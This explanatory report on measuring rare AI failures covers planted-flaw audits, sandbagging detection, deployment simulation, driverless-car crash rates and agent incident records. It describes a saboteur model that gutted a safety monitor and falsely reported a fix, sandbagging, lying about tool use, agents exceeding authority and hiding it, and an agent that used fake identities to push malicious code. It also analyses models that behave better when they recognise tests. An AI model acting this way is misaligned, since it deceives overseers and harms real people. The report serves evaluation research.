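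The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when they had trained the target on documents describing the behaviour. When they had used example conversations and the stronger of two methods of training against confession, success averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about 2 percentage points.

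These figures are close to the 80% and 20% in the table, but nobody knows which kind of planted flaw is more like a real one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that flaws planted by this narrow training may leave clearer traces than flaws that develop gradually during ordinary training. If so, even the lower figure could be too high for real flaws. However, the investigator used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might do better. The experiment cannot measure the false-alarm rate because every target had a planted flaw.

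Repeating a weak search helps less than its average success rate suggests, because some flaws are much harder to find than others. The investigator using ordinary conversation identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on one model. If every flaw had the average 35.5% chance of discovery in each run, ten independent runs would find almost 99% of them. At the 1-in-16 rate, ten more runs would have about a 48% chance of finding the hostility to regulation. The best tool found that flaw in 15 of 16 runs, so changing the method would help far more than repeating it.

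### A blind audit of five models

Planted flaws can also test a whole audit, including the people who carry it out. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work. When one had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, it removed the patterns the monitor searched for and reported that the problem was fixed. An auditor examined these three models and two harmless ones without knowing which were which, using about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditing program.

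The auditor identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models within two hours. The program's own summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. The program had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts individually, but the evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts received the maximum score and the rest received zero, the average would be below 1% of the maximum.

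Catching all three saboteurs is weak evidence of high sensitivity, because an audit with 37% sensitivity would do so about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also had no training in concealment and sometimes sabotaged work outside Anthropic too, which made them easier to catch.

Audits have done much worse against concealed flaws. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell when a model was deliberately underperforming. According to the LessWrong post *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the auditors classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the second phase they caught one of the two underperforming models and wrongly accused two of the three others. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but these results give no reason to trust either an accusation or a clean result.

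### Repeating the tests most likely to fail

A tester with a fixed list of prompts can also search for failures by choosing which prompts to repeat. By the zero-failure calculation, a prompt that passes five times could still fail up to 45% of the time, but running every prompt hundreds of times is expensive. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tried to predict which prompts were worth running that many times.

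Researchers ran 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench five times each on two small models. They then trained a program to predict failures from the wording and meaning of the prompts, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed by how likely they seemed to fail. To check the ranking, they ran every prompt another 150 times. They called a prompt a hidden failure if it passed all five initial runs but failed at least once in the next 150.

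| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Share of the top-ranked tenth that were hidden failures | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of all hidden failures in the top-ranked tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |

Repeating a randomly chosen tenth of the prompts would have found about 10% of the hidden failures. Repeating the top-ranked tenth found roughly twice as many with the same number of runs. Much of the benefit came from ranking prompts higher if they were similar in meaning to known failures, since these were more likely to fail. For Qwen, ranking by that similarity alone did almost as well as the full program. But at least about three-quarters of the hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low ranking is not evidence that a prompt is safe.

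The 40.8% is not a population rate, because the program chose those prompts for their likelihood of failing. Among all the Qwen prompts that had passed five times, the share was 16.0%. A developer who had tested only the top tenth could not have calculated the lower figure. Testing a random sample of the other nine-tenths as well would make this possible. In this case, 13.3% of the rest were hidden failures, and weighting the two groups by size gives

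0.1 × 40.8% + 0.9 × 13.3% ≈ 16%

This is the same kind of correction that importance sampling makes, and it requires some chance of testing every prompt.

The 16% is a share of prompts, not of answers. Going from five runs to 150 doubled the number of prompts known to fail, from 771 to 1,554, but the share of Qwen's answers that were failures across the whole benchmark stayed at about 7.5%. Neither the 16% nor the 7.5% is a failure rate in ordinary use, because people do not send benchmark prompts in those proportions.

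Some of the hidden failures may also be mistakes by the automatic judge, which agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, about 14% of perfectly safe prompts will appear to fail at least once in 150 runs. The much lower share for Gemma suggests the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of Gemma's harmless answers, but it doesn't show how reliable the judge was on Qwen's.

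### OpenAI's deliberately worsened model

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Refusals by the released version are weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can train them away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

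The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they trained it with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges.

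On one set of questions about making biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed that ability.

The researchers compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had already judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It performed about as well as o3 on tests by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on the hacking challenges, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

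They also compared the retrained gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most biology tests, at least one of these models scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The retrained version was generally the most capable in biology, by a small margin. Nobody had retrained the other three in the same way, so the comparison probably exaggerated the added risk from gpt-oss.

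According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field even after retraining. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to release the model.

The highest score in a search is only a lower limit on what the model could do. Outsiders may still find better methods, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them. An engineer who assumes a river's lowest recorded flow can rely on a physical record, but no comparable record exists of the best way to retrain a model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, that their software tools were simple, and that an attacker could restore biology documents OpenAI had filtered out.

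The researchers reply that they used OpenAI's strongest internal training methods, which few attackers could match. None of the several other methods they tried improved the model's hacking by more than four percentage points. Restoring the documents missing from its training data might not help quickly either, since OpenAI's o4-mini had trained on about twice as much biology data as the model had and performed about the same on biology tests.

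This is a good answer for attackers with 2025 methods, but it doesn't cover methods invented later. A later attacker might prefer to use those methods on a newer open-weight model, in which case gpt-oss would add little risk. But developers could use that argument to justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering total risk as well as added risk.

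### Typical users in a biology laboratory

OpenAI's biology tests consisted of written questions, and a model that answers them well may be less useful to someone working in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The study randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

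Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models having no effect, cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters, or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an effect of that size, the trial was closer to the 20% search than to the 80% one.

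Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without them. An analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

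Hong and colleagues say the trial may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The models' safety classifiers were switched off, as a worst-case test would require, but the users were novices with only four hours of training in using the models. Forty percent of the participants given language models never uploaded a photograph for advice. More capable models have come out since mid-2025, and future users may be better at getting help from them.

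An average over ordinary users can also hide a large effect on a few. Suppose one novice in 200 would fail at the work alone but finish it with a language model. A group of 77 has a 68% chance of containing no such person, and one extra success would not stand out from the four or five that occurred anyway. Researchers could instead recruit novices who are unusually skilled with language models. Their successes would show what such people can do with a model's help, but not how common they are.

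## Simulated deployment and the record of systems in use

A developer with a model in service has a large sample of real user conversations. It can use them to forecast how often the next model will misbehave, then check the forecast once that model is in use. For driverless cars and AI agents, records of real operation are also evidence in themselves, and they include failures that earlier tests did not reveal.

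### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls its forecasting method deployment simulation and published it in June 2026. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
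4. Write a fixed grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model grade every reply. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions, and compare the results with the forecast.

For example, if 20 of 200,000 simulated replies contain a lie about using a tool, the forecast for that behaviour is 10 per 100,000. Because the messages come from ordinary use, such shares estimate real rates. Real conversations also contain few signs that the model is being tested.

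*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a trial with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It covers four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The results do not cover business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files or users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, all of which the researchers excluded.

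### Predicting which failures will become more common

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both were available for nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

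Three of the six cases that the challenging prompts got wrong were for extremist content. None of the models failed any of those prompts, so the scores could not show which model was worse. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. The simulation's forecasts for extremism are also fragile, because they were around 1 per 100,000, or about two replies in a sample of 200,000. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

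The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of 1.5-fold. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of this size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 7. Some errors were much larger, as these forecasts for GPT-5.4 show (figures per 100,000 replies).

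| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation underpredicted the rate of this behavior by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given an error of about a factor of three.

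### The hypothesis that failed

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, the researchers preregistered three hypotheses, putting their predictions and statistical tests on public record. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than assuming no change. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

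The researchers point out that the simulation did better than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the 9 others. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold for the first group. A developer also cannot know before release which behaviours belong to that group. Still, a forecast of no change can never predict an increase. A developer could reasonably prefer a method that has a similar average error but sometimes predicts one, as the simulation did for lying about tools.

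The second hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast rates better than the challenging prompts, has weak support. After seeing the results, the researchers found an error in how they had calculated the challenging-prompt forecasts. Correcting it raised the p-value for the simulation's advantage from 0.006 to 0.047, and they no longer describe the test as confirmatory. They also corrected a mistyped rate that had favoured the simulation in the first test. They had revised the forecasts on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes, so the forecasts were still blind.

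### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users change what they ask or because the simulation differs from the live service. To separate these causes, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages were unchanged, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main source of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

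The researchers suspect that the main fault was running the model through software that differed from the live service's, and they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and nobody wants an untested model to change live systems during a safety test. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the tools' responses.

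In a test based on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, a judge model saw a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no extra information, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. The researchers tuned the instructions for both models over eight rounds, and a stronger judge might still find differences. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real sessions, which is a more useful check for forecasting.

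Changes in users' behaviour also matter. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this, but the variation suggests that developers should use the most recent conversations available.

### How rare a failure the simulation can detect

OpenAI says the method, as tested, cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages.

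The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. The third preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind would occur more than about once in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's real replies. The researchers assumed that their audit would find any new behaviour with at least ten examples in a sample of about 700,000 replies. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear 20 times on average in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

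The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But the result depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence for that is a retrospective test showing that the audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before its release. That behaviour was fairly common, so the test provides little evidence of how well the audit detects subtler ones.

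A larger sample would lower both limits, but slowly. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. The researchers suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling. This would not help with failures that depend on a new tool, since nobody used that tool in the old conversations.

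The simulation also ends after one reply, though some failures become visible only later. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a user who gave ChatGPT an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, and after running it the user complained of losing all their data. OpenAI looks for such cases by having a model search real conversations for signs that the user is becoming upset, then assess whether ChatGPT was the cause. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

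### Simulating deployment with public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's researchers tested how well WildChat works for prediction by having three models each write a new final reply to 100,000 of its conversations. The predictions were off by an average of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

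Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely linked to agents and tools, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. That gap is hard to reconcile with an overall average error of about threefold unless a few enormous errors account for most of the gap. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting, so they are a poor stand-in for long sessions with an agent.

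Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing program, the two methods produced nearly identical rankings. Petri's scenarios are meant to provoke severe misbehaviour, while most WildChat prompts are mundane. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the rankings may agree because ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also affects severe failures. The rankings could also agree because common faults, such as overconfidence, largely determine Petri's overall scores, in which case neither ranking is good evidence about rare, severe failures.

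### Driverless cars: injuries and deaths

Waymo's driverless taxis have the longest published record of any AI system whose failures can kill. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), part of Waymo's own research, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers and covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes than for human drivers.

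*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint awaiting peer review, shows how the evidence differs by severity. The study, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with about 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. The next table scales the study's human crash rates to Waymo's mileage. The last column gives the chance that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have had as few crashes as Waymo had.

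| Worst injury in the crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 43 | Less than one in a billion |
| Nonfatal | 74 | 14 | Less than one in a billion |
| Fatal | 1.1 | 0 | 33% |

Seven more Waymo crashes caused either nonfatal injuries of unknown severity or no injuries, but adding all seven to the 14 would not change the conclusion. The lack of a fatal crash is weak evidence, because a third of fleets no safer than human drivers would also have none. Human drivers are involved in about 68 nonfatal injury crashes for every fatal one, so comparing injury crashes gives a clear result after far fewer miles.

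By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 3 instead of 58. Allowing for chance in so small a number, the reduction is at least about 85% if the human figure is right. The company does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference.

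The mileage Waymo needs to show that its fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers depends on the human rate and on how many fatal crashes Waymo's vehicles have been in. The human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' study had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. The appropriate human rate for comparison with Waymo may be lower, because nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The next table shows the mileage needed for 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

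| Fatal crashes so far | If the human rate is 2.2 per 100 million miles | If it is 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million miles | 272 million |
| 1 | 215 million | 430 million |
| 2 | 286 million | 571 million |

At the higher human rate, Waymo's mileage is enough if its cars have been in no more than one fatal crash. At the lower rate, the mileage is slightly too low even if they have been in none.

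The fall in injuries suggests, but does not establish, that deaths have fallen too. Waymo's cars have no human driver who could be drunk, and Waymo designs them to keep to the speed limit, so they should avoid some of the main causes of fatal crashes. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, all of these were crashes between human drivers, so the simulations could not reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a machine would cause. In 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

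### Making the comparison fair

Companies have had to report even trivial contact with a driverless car, while people leave many crashes unreported. Waymo adjusts for this by raising the injury rate for human drivers to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Teoh and colleagues instead read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That judgement is subjective, but they also found a large reduction for Waymo, 68% fewer crashes of all severities, so an error in one method is unlikely to explain both results.

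Some of the fall in injuries is also due to empty taxis, which have no occupants to injure. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty car. But empty taxis can't explain the 82% fall in crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car.

### Incidents with AI agents

No comparable record exists for AI agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, collects 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 during its own tests of what models can do. Another 24 came from companies' public documents, and METR believes that most of those happened in real use. The other two came from companies that wished to remain anonymous. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so these failures turned up while people were trying to do something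 else.

In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its authority and concealed something. In five cases, the concealment could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. The agent did not effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs in any of the cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

The collection shows that these behaviours occur, but its proportions can't be generalised beyond it. METR chose the most interesting cases from more than 100 instances of cheating in its own tests. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split may reflect how much each company publishes more than how its models behave, since a company that published nothing would contribute no cases.

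### AISI's 122 runs with live internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted both incidents and runs. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

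In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people. It had allowed internet access in earlier tests because it considered the risk acceptable, and it had not reassessed that risk quickly enough as models improved.

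Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0% to 14.6%. Splitting the runs by model gives very different figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and it had behaved the same way, about 26 of them would have contained unsanctioned actions.

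These intervals are also too narrow because they assume the runs were independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single agent.

Even a correct interval would describe only runs of this challenge, with these models, open internet access and no filters. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI warns that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The 8.2% is therefore not an estimate for the public versions of these models, which have filters and mostly do other work. But a company that gives an unfiltered agent a nearly impossible task and open internet access has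 good reason to expect similar behaviour.

### Missing denominators

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of incidents and the amount of use. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 reportable crashes and Waymo's had 64. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate its rate, so these figures do not show which company's cars were safer. The United States has no national requirement to report driverless mileage, and nobody publishes how many tasks AI agents carry out.

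An incident rate can be as misleading as a raw count if the incidents and the miles driven come from different sets of vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) estimates 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous vehicles, close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes it gives for human drivers. But the autonomous vehicle incidents come from several places and include near misses, while the 23.4 million miles are all from California. The analysis still shows why the amount of use matters, because the number of incidents rose very slightly over time while the rate per mile fell. Neither trend was distinguishable from chance.

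Researchers who lack mileage data can instead compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a preprint from October, does this for driverless cars and human drivers. The comparison can show which types make up an unusually large share of crashes, but not whether those types have become more frequent. For example, if a fleet's rear-end crashes stay at 20 while its other crashes fall from 80 to 20, the rear-end share rises from 20% to 50%.

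### Failures that nobody notices or reports

METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. AISI discovered its own incident only because its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days. AISI is now checking past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

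Each way of detecting failures misses particular kinds. OpenAI's search for upset users will find cases where a macro deletes someone's data, but a user who asks for help with a weapon and gets it has no reason to be upset. Sheahan describes a conversation in which ChatGPT helped to write what may have been a romance scam. The search found it because the user's messages to the intended victim expressed distress, which the model misclassified as the user's own. OpenAI also grades replies directly for disallowed content, but only for the kinds of harm on its list.

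### Systems replaced before the evidence accumulates

By the time a system has a long record, its developer has usually changed it. Waymo combines all its software releases in one record, because separate records would each have too little data. The total is weighted towards recent versions, since the fleet has grown quickly, but a dangerous new release could still go unnoticed. A release that was in fatal crashes as often as human drivers, 2.2 times per 100 million miles, would have a 64% chance of driving 20 million miles without one.

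Language models change faster. OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.1 conversations runs from 12 November to 9 December 2025, and its sample for GPT-5.2 begins two days later. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurred less than once in ten million GPT-5.1 replies, OpenAI would have had to grade about 30 million replies, 150 times as many as it sampled, without finding a single failure. Even then, the result might not have held for GPT-5.2.

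## Systems that behave differently when tested

If a system can detect a test and behaves better when it does, running more tests measures its behaviour during tests more precisely but doesn't show how it behaves in ordinary use.

### How many of the tests count

Suppose a system fails once in 100 uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. A tester runs 3,000 tests, sees no failure and uses the rule of three to put the failure rate below 0.1%. The true rate is 1%, ten times higher. Only the 150 or so tests that the system didn't recognise could have produced a failure, so the correct bound is 3/150, or 2%.

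The next table shows how the result depends on the share of tests that the system recognises. The last column gives the chance that a system with this failure rate passes all 3,000 tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests | Correct 95% bound | Chance of passing all 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% | Less than one in a trillion |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 3 in 10 million |
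| 95% | 150 | 2% | 22% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100% | 0 | None | 100% |

If a system recognises a share a of n tests and never fails in those, the bound is

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − a))

At 95% recognition, the tester would need 60,000 clean tests to bring the bound down to 0.1%. The tester seldom knows a, and without it cannot calculate the correction. The 150 unrecognised tests may also be unrepresentative. A test for a severe failure often needs an unusual situation, and the unusual details may reveal that it is a test. If the system recognises all the severe scenarios and fails to recognise only mundane ones, the 150 tests contain no evidence about severe failures.

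A system can also recognise a test and behave as it always does. Let r be its failure rate in recognised tests divided by its rate in unrecognised ones. The bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − a + ar))

With 3,000 tests and 95% recognition, the bound is still 0.1% if recognition makes no difference (r = 1). It is 0.7% if recognition prevents nine failures in ten, and 2% if it prevents all of them. A high recognition rate is therefore a reason to doubt a clean record, but the tester also needs to know how much recognition changes the system's behaviour.

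### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In the US laboratory test, a car runs on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. EPA's 2015 notice of violation listed the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure among the signals the software used.

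The evidence that exposed this came from tests on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on five Californian routes: a highway into Los Angeles, three routes in the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a climb towards Mount Baldy. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a state laboratory.

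| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, relative to the limit | On the road, relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | About half | 15 to 35 times |
| B | Just over a third | 5 to 20 times |
| C | No result reported | At or below the limit, but about 10 times on the mountain route |

Car A emitted about 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory, and car B about 14 to 54 times as much. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The laboratory figures came from two runs of car A and three of car B. A hundred more laboratory runs would have made the averages more precise but no closer to the cars' emissions on the road.

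Cars can emit more on the road for ordinary reasons. Emissions were generally highest on the mountain route, and car B met the limit while cruising steadily on flat stretches of a separate journey of nearly 4,000 kilometres. Car A emitted up to 90% more while cleaning its soot filter, far too little to explain a factor of 15. Cold engines can't explain the gap either, because the road tests started with warm engines and the laboratory cycle includes a cold start. None of the cars showed a fault code, and car C mostly met the limit on the same roads.

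These checks made an innocent explanation less likely, but emission measurements could not identify the cause. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars. In September 2015, after EPA and California's regulator demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

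### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Many US particle monitors run every sixth day, and EPA publishes each year's calendar in advance. This schedule misses some releases by chance, and polluters may also cut their emissions on the published days. If they do, the measured average will be too low no matter how long the monitor runs.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) looked for this effect using a NASA satellite that measures particles at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. He examined 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, similar to the difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days in each cycle did not differ significantly from one another.

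A six-day cycle in the weather, or a fault in the satellite data, would have produced the same pattern at other sites. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring. He also found none at more than 800 sites that monitor toxic pollutants, mostly on the six-day calendar, but have no air quality standard to meet. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterward. Pollution rose on the former monitoring days and changed little on the others, which suggests that people had been reducing pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to other days.

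The gap was largest where a county had most to lose. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's fine-particle level had been above the annual limit, then 15 µg/m³, and was close to zero when the level had been far below it. Suppose a 7% gap lasted all year and applied equally to the air at ground level. A county that averaged 14.5 on monitored days would have a true average of

14.5 × (1 + 5/6 × 0.07) ≈ 15.3

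and would pass while exceeding the limit.

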